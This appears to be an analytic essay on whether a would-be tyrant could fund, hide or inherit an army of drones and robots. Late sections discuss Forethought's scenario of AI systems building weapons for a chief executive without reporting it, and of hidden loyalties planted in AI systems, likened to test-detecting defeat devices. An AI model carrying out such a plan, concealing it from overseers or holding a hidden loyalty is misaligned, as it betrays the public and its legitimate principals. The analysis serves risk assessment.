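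Congress may not provide most of this money. The House passed a resolution with only $60 billion of the $350 billion requested for the whole defence package, according to MeriTalk's *Hegseth Ties Autonomous Warfare Plans to Uncertain Reconciliation Funding* (2026). A Senate committee's regular spending bill includes $6.2 billion for drones and defences against them, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*. The Pentagon's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, has said the Pentagon might give up some expensive conventional weapons to keep buying drones, according to ExecutiveGov's *Pentagon Eyes $50B to Scale Autonomous Weapons Production*.

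### One million small drones

The cost of an army of a million small attack drones depends heavily on where the tyrant buys them and how many people stand ready to use them. In the low case, a government in a low-wage country pays Ukrainian prices, plus $100 for each warhead, and keeps most of the drones in storage. It replaces a fifth of them each year and employs 10,000 people to guard, test and launch them. In the high case, a government pays American prices and wages and keeps the whole force ready at all hours. It replaces every drone each year because designs go out of date quickly, and it keeps one person on duty for every ten drones, which takes 420,000 employees working in shifts.

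| Cost | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|
| Buying the first million | $600 million | $5 billion |
| Replacement, per year | $120 million | $5 billion |
| Storage, per year | $20 million | $200 million |
| Electricity for charging, per year | $0.4 million | $11 million |
| Crews, per year | $200 million | $42 billion |
| Total per year after the first purchase | about $340 million | about $47 billion |

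The storage costs of $20 and $200 per drone are guesses, but they would have to be far off to affect the total much. Electricity adds very little. A small drone's battery holds about a fifth of a kilowatt-hour, so charging a million of them once costs around $30,000. The low case assumes monthly charging and the high case daily charging.

The two totals differ by a factor of about 140, and most of the difference comes from the crews. At the Pentagon's own ratio of $1.33 in support for each dollar spent on drones, a million drones at $5,000 each would cost about $12 billion, which falls between the two totals. That figure is probably too low, because the Pentagon pays many of the soldiers who would operate the drones from other parts of its budget.

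### Why cheap drones cannot hold a street

A million attack drones could kill a very large number of people, but they would be poor guards. Their batteries run down quickly, and strong wind, heavy rain or ice can ground them. If someone ignores a drone guarding a door, it can only explode, which destroys the drone and may damage the building. People can also avoid drones by staying indoors, so attack drones could not force people back to work during a general strike in which everyone stays at home.

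Ground robots can do some of a guard's work. Ukraine's use of them has grown quickly, to nearly 15,000 in 2025, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine on track to receive total of 3 million FPV drones* (2025). RBC-Ukraine (2026) reported that the country's general staff later wrote of replacing personnel with ground robots and producing tens of thousands a year. Some carry machine guns. Ukraine's Third Assault Brigade has said that one armed robot held a position for about six weeks, returning regularly for new batteries and maintenance. That robot only had to shoot at Russian soldiers who came near, whereas one holding a street in an occupied city would have to let most people pass.

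Searching a house is harder. In March 2024 the Massachusetts State Police sent a four-legged robot called Roscoe into a house in Barnstable where a man had barricaded himself. The robot checked two floors and found him in the basement, where he knocked it over and shot it. Police then drove him out with tear gas. The robot saved an officer from going down the stairs first, but officers still operated it, surrounded the house and made the arrest.

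A robot of that type cost about $75,000 at launch, and Los Angeles accepted one in 2023 as a gift worth nearly $280,000, including equipment and support. Humanoid robots can be much cheaper. The Chinese company Unitree offered a small one for $5,900 in 2025, and the American-Norwegian company 1X announced a household model for $20,000. The household robot needs a remote human operator for chores it hasn't learned. Nobody sells a robot that could handcuff someone who fights back, and we can't infer much from either price about what one would cost.

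If somebody did, each robot might cost anywhere from $20,000, like the household model, to $200,000. The next table gives the yearly cost of 1.6 million of them, assuming that each robot lasts five years and each crew member costs $100,000 a year. It leaves out spare parts.

| People on duty | Robots at $20,000 | Robots at $200,000 |
|---|---|---|
| One per robot | $678 billion | $736 billion |
| One per 10 robots | $74 billion | $131 billion |
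| One per 100 robots | $13 billion | $71 billion |

At the same wage, the 6.8 million soldiers and police these robots would replace would cost $680 billion. The tyrant therefore saves nothing if each robot needs one person on duty, but if every ten robots need only one, even the expensive robots cut the bill by four-fifths. Cutting the number of people per robot to a tenth saves more than cutting the robot's price to a tenth, unless the crews are already very small.

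### Who could pay

The United States could afford any of the totals in that table. The Pentagon's full request for 2027 is $1,450 billion, about twice the highest total. The drone part of the request alone would rank among the world's ten largest military budgets, ahead of those of Ukraine, South Korea and Israel, according to Ars Technica's *Pentagon wants $54B for drones, more than most nations' military budgets* (2026). China's official military budget was about $245 billion in 2025, and its wages are lower. For a major power, the limits are political and technical, and a leader who takes over an existing robot army does not have to pay to build it.

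A small dictatorship has less money but also fewer people to control. In a country of 10 million, a force of 20 soldiers and police per thousand inhabitants would number 200,000. About 48,000 robots working around the clock could replace them, and at $20,000 each would cost just under $1 billion. If one person were on duty for every ten robots and each worker earned $20,000 a year, the force would cost about $600 million a year, including replacement robots. Many dictatorships could afford that, especially those with oil.

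But robots might not save any money. If the same country has conscripts who cost $3,000 a year each, 200,000 of them also cost $600 million. A poor dictator would therefore buy robots mainly because they are less likely to mutiny, and selectorate theory predicts that he would value this highly. For now he can buy attack drones but not robots that can make arrests, so he would still need most of the conscripts.

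The largest companies have enough money for the million drones. Apple made a profit of about $112 billion in its 2025 financial year, more than twice the yearly cost in the high case. But a company's profits belong to its shareholders, and an executive who wanted to spend them on a private army would have to persuade or deceive the board and the auditors.

Forbes counted more than 3,000 billionaires in 2025, and on paper every one of them could buy a million drones at Ukrainian prices. A billionaire could therefore afford the cheapest version of a robot army, but nobody has the money for a private army that could hold a large country. With the cheaper robots and one person on duty for every ten of them, such an army would cost $74 billion a year. That would use up a $400 billion fortune in under six years, or sooner if selling so many shares made their price collapse.

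At least one very rich man, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, makes attack drones. He founded and funded Perennial Autonomy, whose drone won the long-range category of the second competition, according to TechRadar's *US drone company owned by Google's former CEO*. Military Times' *Neros, Perennial Autonomy lead in Pentagon's drone competition* (2026) reported that the Pentagon ordered 8,000 drones from Perennial and another 14,000 from Neros, a company started by drone racers. Perennial also has a $500 million contract to supply anti-drone equipment. Schmidt's business is public and legal, and its customers are governments. His example suggests that one person's fortune can pay for designing a good attack drone and setting up a company to make it. The large sums for mass production come from the state, which can see what it has paid for.

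A private army would also face a government that can buy defences. A Ukrainian drone that intercepts other drones costs about $2,500, while a Patriot missile that can do the same job costs more than $3 million, according to Just Security. The Pentagon wants to spend $14.4 billion to protect more than 250 sites against drones. A plotter with a million cheap drones might therefore find the most important buildings the best defended. An officer who controlled both the government's drones and its defences could order the defences to let the drones through.

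### Motors, magnets and chips

Building a robot army takes suppliers willing to sell the parts, as well as money. Roblin (2026) reports in *Component Shortages Slow FPV Deliveries From Drone Dominance Gauntlet 1 Winners* that the Pentagon wanted eleven companies to deliver all the drones in its first round of orders within four and a half months. After more than five months, they had delivered 13,440 of 22,320, and only three had finished. American law forbids the military to use many Chinese components, and Roblin thinks the most likely cause of the delay is that countries other than China make too few motors, batteries, sensors and chips.

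Ukraine and Russia avoid this shortage by buying Chinese parts. Ukraine's security council says the country has managed to make components itself, while Roblin writes that both countries' mass production relies on cheap Chinese ones. Both may be partly true, since a workshop can wind its own motors and still import the magnets.

China makes around nine-tenths of the world's rare-earth magnets, which small electric motors need. When it restricted exports in April 2025, Ford had to close a car factory in Chicago for a week. The Pentagon's 2027 budget request includes $48.7 billion for critical minerals, nearly as much as it requests for the whole drone programme, though the minerals are for every kind of weapon.

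This dependence would be a serious problem for a tyrant whom China opposed, but only while the army was growing or wearing out. A one-night coup needs no new parts, but by withholding them a supplier could slowly weaken a regime that had to keep its machines running for years. Suppliers might still choose to sell, however, as Chinese manufacturers have sold parts that ended up on both sides of the war in Ukraine.

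Restrictions on chips have also failed at times. Simmons-Edler and colleagues note that Russia's Lancet attack drone has used a small computing module from the American company Nvidia to track its targets. They say a handful of countries have historically controlled chip manufacturing, AI expertise and the necessary data, but they expect the weapons to spread anyway and advise governments not to rely on restricting hardware or software. They cite a count of at least 24 models of loitering munition in 16 countries. A small dictatorship can therefore buy from several sellers, though it would depend on them for spare parts and software updates, and might never know whether the sellers could switch its weapons off.

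### Whether dictatorships lag behind

In 2013, the sceptic gave two reasons for doubting that dictators would benefit. Stable democracies made most of the complex weapons, and economic development tends to make countries democratic, so a country able to build a robot army would probably be a democracy by the time it did. The sceptic was very confident that the Chinese government would adopt safeguards, partly because China seemed to be moving towards democracy, and gave Iran and Russia each about a 50% chance of doing so.

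The first reason was fair for fighter aircraft, but small drones are much simpler. Ukraine's commander-in-chief said in May 2026 that Russia planned to make 7.3 million small attack drones that year, according to Kyiv Post's *Russia Plans 7.3 Million FPV Drones in 2026, Syrsky Warns* (2026). The Ukrainian general staff said this was 3 million more than in 2025. These are Ukraine's estimates of its enemy's plan, so actual output may be lower. But even a tenth of the planned number would be about 12 times the 60,000 drones that the Pentagon intended to order in its second round. Iran designed the Shahed, the long-range attack drone that Russia now builds in large numbers.

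China has gone further than either. The Chinese company DJI sells most of the world's civilian camera drones. According to the International Federation of Robotics, Chinese factories installed about 295,000 industrial robots in 2024, more than the rest of the world combined. Chinese companies also shipped most of the humanoid robots sold in 2025. These are civilian products, and a humanoid that can dance may not be able to search a house. But a country would need the same kinds of factories, engineers and suppliers to build millions of armed machines, and the United States is spending tens of billions of dollars to get an industry like that. China still has trouble making the most advanced chips, which is its main gap. Small drones can work without these chips, but robots that have to interpret what is happening in a crowded street may need them.

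China's recent history is evidence against the second reason. Its income per person nearly doubled in dollar terms between 2013 and 2024, yet in 2018 its legislature abolished the two-term limit for presidents. Development may still make countries more democratic over a longer period. But China, which has the largest drone and robot industries, is a one-party state today, and its leaders could pay for a robot army without an independent legislature's approval.

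## Whether such an army could be built in secret

A private builder, or an officer planning a coup in a democracy, would need secrecy, whereas a one-party state can arm itself openly. One critic in the 2013 thread thought that no tyrant could hide an illegal weapons project with more than a million workers. The participant who made the headcount had already described how to keep most of them ignorant. A company could build robots that stopped just short of lethal autonomy, tell its staff that they were for something else, and have a handful of people make the final changes. The participant suggested that the important number might be how many employees knew the real plan.

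### Three secrets

A tyrant may have to hide that a project exists, what its products are for, or who will command them. Everyone who works in a hidden factory knows it exists, but fewer need to know what its products are for. A worker who winds motors, for example, can believe they are for farm drones. Only the plotters, and whoever changes the machines' software or the chain of command for them, need to know of the plan to take command.

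A private person who builds armed machines illegally has to hide all of this. The head of a large robotics company could advertise the factories and hide only the intention to arm the robots and use them against the government. An officer in a country with a lawful robot army has to hide only the plan to take it over. We can therefore infer little about secrecy from the workforce of 539,000 until we know how many of those people would have to know who would command the machines.

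The German officers who tried to overthrow Hitler in July 1944 had to hide only their own command of the troops. Hitler had approved a plan called Valkyrie, under which the reserve army would restore order if there was an uprising in Germany. The plotters rewrote it so that the same troops would occupy Berlin and arrest the leaders of the SS. They issued the orders even though Claus von Stauffenberg's bomb had failed to kill Hitler. Major Otto Remer's guard battalion sealed off the government quarter because his superiors had told him that Hitler was dead. Then Joseph Goebbels put Remer on the telephone with Hitler, and Remer turned his men against the plotters.

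The plotters hid their purpose for months from the soldiers they relied on, but the soldiers changed sides within hours of finding out whom they were serving, which in this case saved a tyrant. A machine that accepted the plotters' commands would not have responded to the telephone call, so a plotter with machines would not have to keep deceiving the troops after the coup began.

### A formula for leaks

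Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, proposed a way to estimate how long a group can keep a secret. Grimes, a physicist, wanted to test claims such as the one that NASA faked the moon landings. He assumed that a single leak by a single person exposes the whole conspiracy, and he left out the possibility that outsiders discover it for themselves. If each person has a probability p of causing such a leak in a given year, the chance that at least one of N people does so is:

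φ = 1 − (1 − p)^N

Grimes treated φ as the yearly rate of failure. The chance of exposure within t years is then:

L = 1 − e^(−φt)

Grimes estimated p from three secrets that had come out: PRISM, the surveillance programme of the American National Security Agency (NSA) that Edward Snowden revealed in 2013; the Tuskegee study, in which American public health officials withheld penicillin from Black men with syphilis; and the misleading forensic evidence that the FBI's laboratory produced for criminal trials. For each case he assumed that the chance of exposure had reached at least one half by the time the secret came out. PRISM, with the NSA's 30,000 staff over six years, gives a leak rate of 4.09 per million people per year. Tuskegee, with 6,700 people over 25 years, gives 4.20. The FBI case involved only 500 people over six years, so its rate is 245 per million.

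The table applies the lowest and highest rates to different numbers of people who know a tyrant's plan.

| People who know | Chance of exposure in ten years, lowest rate | Chance of exposure in ten years, highest rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.2% | 11% |
| 500 | 2% | 68% |
| 5,000 | 18% | 99.9% |
| 539,000 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

If all 539,000 workers knew the plan, even the lowest rate would produce about 2.2 leaks a year, so the critic in the thread was right about a project of that kind. If only 500 people knew, the chance of a leak would depend almost entirely on which rate applies, and the evidence for choosing between the rates is poor.

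Grimes's original paper also had mathematical mistakes. Its curves for a group whose members gradually die showed the chance that the secret had already come out rising and then falling, which is impossible. A reader compared this to a medical study in which dead patients come back to life (nmrqip, 2016, *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section*). Grimes's *Correction* (2016) replaced the formula for groups that change in size but did not change the results for groups of constant size, including the results used here.

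The constant-size formula has a smaller problem. Because φ is a probability, it cannot exceed one, so the formula implies that even the largest conspiracy would take about three years to reach a 95% chance of exposure. For 539,000 people it gives a 59% chance in the first year, while 2.2 expected leaks a year should give 89%. *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* (Grimes, 2021) uses the same lowest rate but counts in weeks, which mostly removes the problem. Grimes had calculated in 2016 that a conspiracy of 714,000 drug company employees would take more than three years to reach 95%. His 2021 figure for about 887,000 employees was 45 weeks, mostly because of the change of units. For 500 people at the lowest rate, the choice of unit makes almost no difference.

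The leak rate is far more doubtful. Another commenter on the journal's site objected that nobody can derive a general rate from three cases, one of which differs from the others by a factor of more than 50. The paper's editor replied that three estimates were better than none. The philosopher Kurtis Hagen's *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?* (2022) raises further objections, some of them from other philosophers. It points out that Grimes used only secrets that had come out. Including those that never did would lower the rate, but nobody can count them. But Grimes also counted an institution's entire staff as conspirators, although most NSA employees probably knew nothing about PRISM. If only 300 of the 30,000 knew, each was about a hundred times as likely to expose it as the lowest rate implies.

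This second objection undermines the 2% in the table. That figure takes a leak rate averaged over people who mostly did not know a secret and applies it to 500 people who all do. The 68% is probably a fairer comparison, though the FBI figure also includes staff who may have known nothing. Grimes accepted that choosing exposed cases might bias the rate upwards, but he thought his generous assumptions about numbers outweighed this. He may be right, but we still cannot use the formula to determine whether 500 careful plotters could keep their secret for ten years.

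Hagen also notes that the people who exposed Grimes's three cases were not conspirators. Snowden, Peter Buxtun at the Public Health Service and Frederic Whitehurst at the FBI each discovered what colleagues were doing and objected. A tyrant therefore has to worry about everyone who could notice the plan as well as everyone who has agreed to it. But exposure does not necessarily defeat a conspiracy. Plotters need secrecy only until they have won, and people may not believe an earlier warning.

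### The Manhattan Project

The American project to build the atomic bomb shows how many people can work on a secret without knowing what it is. It employed about 125,000 people at its peak, but the historian Alex Wellerstein explained on his blog, Restricted Data (2013), that more took part overall because workers came and went. Scientific American's *What Was the Manhattan Project?* gives a total of more than 600,000, and officials deliberately did not tell most of them the purpose of their work. The project cost about $2 billion, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *20 Little-Known Facts About the $2 Billion Manhattan Project* (2025). Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* describes its workforce and factories as comparable in size to the American car industry by the end of the war.

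General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, divided the work so that most participants did not know its purpose, a practice called compartmentalisation. Bill Wilcox, who worked at Oak Ridge in Tennessee, asked at his job interview what he would be doing and learned only that it was secret. According to Nuclear Museum's *Spotlight*, only project officials and top scientists knew the aim. Live Science's *What was the Manhattan Project?* reports that Oak Ridge grew to 75,000 inhabitants and did not appear on maps. Residents must have realised that the city was secret, but they did not know why it was there.

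Compartmentalisation worked less well for the designers. The Atomic Heritage Foundation's *Security and Secrecy* recounts that scientists rebelled against it, and that Robert Oppenheimer insisted on weekly colloquia at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb. The scientists could not solve the bomb's design problems without discussing them. Engineers who write software for recognising human targets would also know that they were making a weapon, though they would not have to know who would command it.

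Congress funded the atomic bomb without knowing it, because the War Department hid the money in larger budget items. In 1944 officials told a few House and Senate leaders about the project, and they agreed to keep funding it. In 1943 Harry Truman, then a senator investigating waste in military spending, had asked about a huge plant in Washington State. The secretary of war asked him to leave it alone, and he did. Truman received a full briefing only in April 1945, nearly two weeks after becoming president.

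The secret leaked often, and security officers handled more than 1,500 cases in which information had reached unauthorized people. In March 1944 the *Cleveland Press* reported on a forbidden city in New Mexico and named Oppenheimer as the man in charge, but the article's writer could only guess what Oppenheimer was making. In the Soviet Union, the physicist Georgy Flyorov had noticed by 1942 that American scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and he wrote to Stalin to explain what he thought this meant. Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall, who both worked at Los Alamos, gave Soviet intelligence details of the bomb's design.

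Grimes's assumption that one leak is fatal did not hold for the Manhattan Project. Most of the leaks revealed only a fragment, and the people who learned the most passed what they knew to a foreign government that also wanted it kept secret. The American public learned of the bomb on 6 August 1945, when Truman announced that the United States had used it on Hiroshima.

The Manhattan Project hid its existence and purpose from almost everyone, but its workers knew that they served the American government in a war that most of them supported. Newspaper editors cooperated when the censors asked them not to mention atomic energy, and someone who guessed the truth had little reason to publish it. By contrast, a worker who discovered that a private company was arming robots against the government would have good reason to call the police, who would respond.

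### Germany's hidden rearmament

The 1919 Treaty of Versailles limited the German army to 100,000 men and banned tanks, military aircraft and submarines. The army began to evade these limits within a few years. A small office in its headquarters arranged secret cooperation with the Soviet Union, where foreign inspectors could not go. German pilots trained at Lipetsk from 1925, and tank crews later trained near Kazan in vehicles that official papers called tractors. The navy put money into a design office in the Netherlands that developed submarines for foreign customers.

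Allied inspectors worked inside Germany from 1920 to 1927. German liaison officers accompanied them and often knew in advance where they were going, but the inspectors still found a great deal. After a large inspection in 1924, the Allies accused Germany of serious violations and delayed their withdrawal from Cologne. But Britain wanted better relations and more trade, and the occupation of the Ruhr in 1923 had been costly for France. At Locarno in 1925 the governments settled Germany's western borders, and in January 1927 the Allies withdrew the inspectors with some complaints unresolved.

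The arrangements with the Soviet Union had already become public in December 1926, when the *Manchester Guardian* reported on them and the Social Democrat Philipp Scheidemann denounced them in the German parliament. The government fell the day after his speech, but the training in Russia continued until 1933. After Carl von Ossietzky's magazine published an article about hidden military aviation in 1929, a court sentenced him and the article's author to 18 months in prison for betraying secrets.

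At first a few officers and ministers knew the most. In 1928 the heads of the army and navy told the cabinet about their violations, and the cabinet took responsibility for them from then on. The secret lasted because the people who learned it approved, lacked the power to stop it, or thought that stopping it would require too great a sacrifice. Even so, the hidden work produced little more than designs, experience and a few trained men, including about 120 fighter pilots. Germany began building a mass army and air force after Hitler took power, and in March 1935 he announced both to the world. Foreign governments knew and did not act, but a private tyrant could not expect the same patience from the government he wanted to overthrow.

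### Biopreparat

The Soviet Union signed the treaty banning biological weapons in 1972 and soon afterwards set up Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian maker of vaccines and other medical products. It did make some, but its main task was to develop biological weapons. At its height it had dozens of sites and about 30,000 employees, according to Kanatjan Alibekov, its former deputy head. Staff received different explanations depending on their rank, and many were told that their research was purely defensive.

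In 1979 a military plant in Sverdlovsk, part of another branch of the Soviet programme, released anthrax spores that killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected the truth, but several respected scientists found the meat explanation plausible, and outsiders could not investigate properly on site until 1992. The accident alerted foreign governments but did not reveal how large the programme was.

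They learned that in October 1989 from Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad and defected to Britain during a visit to Paris. The British and American governments raised his information privately with the Soviet leadership, and inspectors toured several sites in January 1991, where their hosts continued to deny everything. Alibekov moved to the United States in 1992 and confirmed Pasechnik's account.

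So Biopreparat had kept its purpose hidden for about 16 years. Assuming a constant staff of 30,000, we would expect two leaks serious enough to expose the programme in that time at Grimes's lowest rate, which is close to what happened, and seven a year at his highest. The match is only weak support for the lowest rate, because the calculation again counts the whole staff, and because Soviet citizens who wanted to reveal a secret had no free press to turn to and usually could not leave the country. Pasechnik exposed the programme during a rare trip abroad.

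States ran the American, German and Soviet projects and could tax, censor and imprison people to protect them. The closest private attempt was by the Japanese religious group Aum Shinrikyo, which had about 10,000 members in Japan, a great deal of money and several trained chemists. In the early 1990s it built a plant to make the nerve agent sarin and tried to mass-produce assault rifles, but finished hardly any. Neighbours complained about strange smells, and police found traces of sarin in the soil near the plant. In March 1995, with a police raid approaching, the group released sarin on the Tokyo underground. Its attacks there and in the city of Matsumoto killed more than 20 people. Aum Shinrikyo never had anything like an army, but it kept its secret long enough to commit mass murder, partly because the police were slow to act against a registered religion.

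### A build-out with hardly any workers

Forethought agrees with the sceptics about the present. It says in its report that building a large military force is slow, needs many people and is almost impossible to hide, so a government would shut down a private army long before it became dangerous. But it argues that advanced AI could change this by doing the work of people who might reveal the plan. It expects a single AI project to contribute more mental labour to weapons research in a few months than the rest of the world does in a decade.

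In Forethought's example, a company has replaced all its employees with AI and robots, raised trillions of dollars and built a huge number of factories. When the government tries to break up the monopoly, the chief executive orders the robots to make tiny drones and uses them to attack the country's leaders. Forethought also describes a version inside the state, in which a president or senior officer misuses procurement rules to build a personal guard.

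The company in this example doesn't need to hide its factories, since it is one of the most famous in the world and the government is already taking legal action against it. It needs secrecy only from the time the chief executive orders the weapons until they are ready. The shorter that period, the more people can know about the project without exposing it. Under Grimes's formula, at his lowest leak rate, the chance of exposure stays below 5% if at most 1,257 people know about a ten-year project, or nearly 13,000 for a one-year project.

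The scenario assumes all of the following:

- AI can design effective weapons with almost no human engineers.
- Robots can build and run the factories, including repairs and the transport of materials.
- The company's AI is far ahead of everyone else's, and the government doesn't know how far.
- The AI systems carry out the plan and do not report it.
- Suppliers, banks and officials do not ask what the materials are for, or accept a false answer.
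- The government cannot react in the time between the order and the attack.

Only the first of these is close to being true, and only for work at a computer. As long as factories need people, the workers who install a new production line will see what it makes. Converting factories has also been slow in the past. American companies stopped making civilian cars in February 1942, but Ford's bomber plant at Willow Run, begun in 1941, didn't reach its target of about one aircraft an hour until 1944. Small drones are much simpler than bombers, and a factory that already made camera drones could convert much faster. Explosives would be harder to acquire in secret, because an ordinary robotics company has no reason to own them.

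Even if the AI systems were obedient, their records could expose the executive's plan. Software normally logs the instructions it receives, and a company of this size would have auditors, customers and regulators who might ask to see the logs. A loyal or frightened employee may never reveal the plan, but anyone who gets access to a complete log can read it. The executive would have to order the systems not to keep such records, and the gap might itself look suspicious.

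Forethought's scenario, in which the force is built inside the state, needs much less new technology. A president can create a guard unit with public money, recruit for it openly and classify its equipment. Only the intention to use it against the legislature has to stay secret, and the president may not have formed that intention when the first machines arrive. For this reason, Forethought recommends that no small group of officials be able to develop AI-designed weapons without oversight from other parts of government.

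### What outsiders could see

Even a project without workers would leave physical traces, which would be more visible the more machines it built. A million small quadcopters would need four million motors and about 1,000 tonnes of explosive, at one kilogram per quadcopter. Motor makers would notice an order that large, and governments license the manufacture and storage of explosives. Two thousand quadcopters would need 8,000 motors, which would not stand out in a market that supplies millions. A force that could seize a few buildings would therefore leave far fewer traces than one that could hold a country.

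A government could learn little about the drones from their electricity use. Charging a million of them once takes about 200 megawatt-hours, roughly what 7,000 American homes use in a day. The AI systems in Forethought's scenario would need far more, because the largest data centres use as much power as a city. A government could easily find such a data centre from its power supply and cooling equipment, but could not tell from its electricity use whether the computers were designing medicines or weapons.

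Satellites have a similar limitation, because they can show a building but not what is inside it. Commercial companies now photograph most of the Earth's land every day, so nobody can put up a large factory unseen. But American analysts had satellite images of a large building in the Syrian desert before they knew it housed a nuclear reactor, and it took photographs from inside to settle the question in 2007. A drone factory would be even harder to recognise, because it looks like any other electronics plant. Ukraine has also shown that small workshops can make drones in large numbers without a big factory.

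Tests are harder to disguise. Engineers can test a lot in simulation, but eventually they have to fly the machines together, in bad weather and near buildings, and check that the weapons work. Neighbours hear explosions, and radio receivers pick up control signals. An army on its own training ground or a company with a legal defence contract could explain all of this, but a company that claimed to make delivery drones could explain the flights and not the explosions.

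Ukraine's attack on Russian air bases in June 2025 shows that a small force can escape detection despite these traces. During its long preparations, Ukraine moved the drones thousands of kilometres into a country whose large security service was looking for this kind of operation. Russian media reported that the truck drivers thought they were delivering wooden cabins. But Ukraine had a state intelligence service to plan the attack, needed the drones to work only once, and did not try to occupy anything.

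### Machines that someone changes later

Altering robots after they have left the factory, as the participant suggested, avoids most of these traces. A government orders the machines, the factories are public, and the tests are legal. A few people then change what the machines will do, or whose commands they accept. Nobody has done this with an army, but in some civilian cases a few insiders hid a function in a product that many people made and used.

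Volkswagen sold about 11 million diesel cars with software that ran the pollution controls properly only when it detected an official emissions test. Thousands of people designed, built and sold these cars, and most of them did not know about the deception. The cars passed their official tests for years. Insiders who knew kept quiet, and the deception came to light after outside researchers at West Virginia University measured the exhaust on the road, under conditions the software was not designed to recognise as a test.

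The Swiss company Crypto AG sold encryption machines to more than 120 countries. From 1970 the American and West German intelligence services secretly owned the company and had it weaken many of the machines so that the services could read customers' messages. Most of the staff did not know. In 1992 Iran arrested Hans Bühler, a Crypto AG salesman, and held him for nine months, although he had never learned what was wrong with the machines. Journalists published the full story only in 2020. The customers owned the machines, used them every day and had good reason to check them, but for decades many did not find out who else could read their messages.

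In both cases the product did its ordinary work well, so its users had no reason to complain. A military machine that fought normally and obeyed a hidden commander only when that person called on it would also give its users no reason to complain. Forethought thinks it would be very difficult today to insert such a secret loyalty into a leading AI system without colleagues noticing, because it takes a lot of technical work and current methods are easy to detect. It expects this to become easier when AI systems do most of the work of building their successors, because an executive could then tell those systems to do it without involving anyone else.

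A hidden loyalty would have to survive software updates, repairs and years of use by people who did not know about it. If an update removed it, a conspirator who had retired or lost access might be unable to restore it. Conspirators could avoid that risk by changing the machines just before a coup, but they would need access to a large part of the force at once, and the technicians who normally install updates might ask why this one had skipped the usual checks.

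## Elections and the takeover of an army built lawfully

An elected leader would take office with the machines already accepting the government's orders, whereas conspirators would have to alter them in secret. One participant in the 2013 thread thought the main danger was that a country would create the army in the usual way, and one person could then control it far more easily than human soldiers. Another described an American version in which a trusted president starts to build killer robots and wins a second term. After eight years the army is strong enough to kill every American, and an election decides who commands it next.

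In this scenario nobody recruits for a tyrant or hides a factory, so the sceptics' only remaining objection is the one about crews. Voters who approve of the army are judging their current leader, but they are also giving the machines to successors they don't yet know. Every president already inherits an army that earlier presidents built, but so far that army has always had officers who can refuse an order.

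### Autonomous units in late 2026

Several states are forming units for unmanned weapons, though none has an army like the one in the story. In 2024 Ukraine became the first country to create a separate military branch for them, according to Mediafax's *Rusia copiază modelul militar ucrainean. Ce ordin a dat Vladimir Putin*. Russia announced its own Unmanned Systems Forces in November 2025. Militarnyi's *Russia Establishes Unmanned Systems Forces* (2026) reports that six of its brigades answer to military districts or the airborne forces, and two belong to the reserve of the supreme commander-in-chief, President Vladimir Putin. Those two are outside the regional chains of command, but they are not a palace guard, because commanders normally send such a reserve wherever the front needs it.

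Germany plans to spread its drones more widely. Defence24's *Germany is creating an unmanned systems regiment* reports that the regiment will start in 2027 with about 300 soldiers, grow to about 600 and serve under one armoured division. Ordinary brigades and battalions will also get their own drones. A chancellor who wanted to misuse the drones would therefore need many separate commanders to cooperate.

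The United States is moving towards a central organisation for autonomous warfare. On 30 September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). The command does not exist yet. According to the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*, the president can create it under existing law and must then notify Congress within 60 days. The Senate would have to confirm the commander, and the budget and purchasing powers that Hegseth wants may require legislation. The army, navy and air force would still do most of the buying, which would limit the new headquarters' control.

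The Pentagon plans to choose a commander for its new Autonomous Warfare Command by 7 January 2027 and to have the command partly working by 1 October, according to a memo that Vincent (2026) obtained and reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. Under the memo, the defense secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary" if Congress passes no law. *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth's new autonomous command* (Myers, 2026) reports that the start-up funds depend on a spending bill that may not pass. The American military headquarters for Latin America has launched its own Autonomous Warfare Command to work against drug cartels and respond to disasters, according to MeriTalk's *Hegseth signals new autonomous warfare sub unified command*.

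People still choose the targets in most drone attacks. Salon's *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones* (2026), by a specialist in weapons technology, estimates that AI-guided drones are a small percentage of the millions Russia and Ukraine have used. One exception is the Russian V2U, which can apparently pick its own targets after launch. Ukrainian analysts found that versions recovered in late 2025 had no equipment for communicating with an operator. In July 2026 Russian operators chose a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia as a target area and left the exact aim point to the drone's software. The strike killed three civilians. In UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication*, a Ukrainian expert says operators will remain necessary in the short and medium term, partly because a drone that makes a mistake on a 200-kilometre flight could threaten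 its own side.

Nobody has reported that the United States uses offensive weapons that choose their own targets, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026). But some American weapons could do so if their owners allowed it. Anduril's Altius drone can carry out a whole attack by itself, yet the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still had to approve each strike. Such a restriction is a policy, which a later leader can change much faster than engineers can design a weapon. In mid-2026 the White House told the Pentagon to review its directive on autonomous weapons within 90 days.

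A leader who took over any of these forces today would still depend on thousands of operators and mechanics. The new commands matter more for the future, because they create the headquarters, career paths and purchasing arrangements through which a country could build a much larger force that relies less on human crews.

### The 5% estimate

The participant who told the story of the inherited army guessed that each election has at least a 5% chance of choosing the wrong person. This could be a tyrant, a sociopath, a decent person whom great power would corrupt, or somebody too foolish to understand the danger. They added these chances over the rest of their life and got 62.5%, which implies 12.5 elections, or fifty years.

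Adding up the chances for each election overstates the risk, and after twenty-one elections it would give a probability above 100%. If each election independently has a 5% chance of going wrong, the chance that at least one of n elections does so is 1 − 0.95ⁿ. That is about 47% for 12.5 elections and first passes one half at the fourteenth, at 51%. The participant was therefore wrong to say that a dangerous leader was more likely than not within fifty years, but only by a few percentage points. The estimate depends far more on its assumptions than on this correction.

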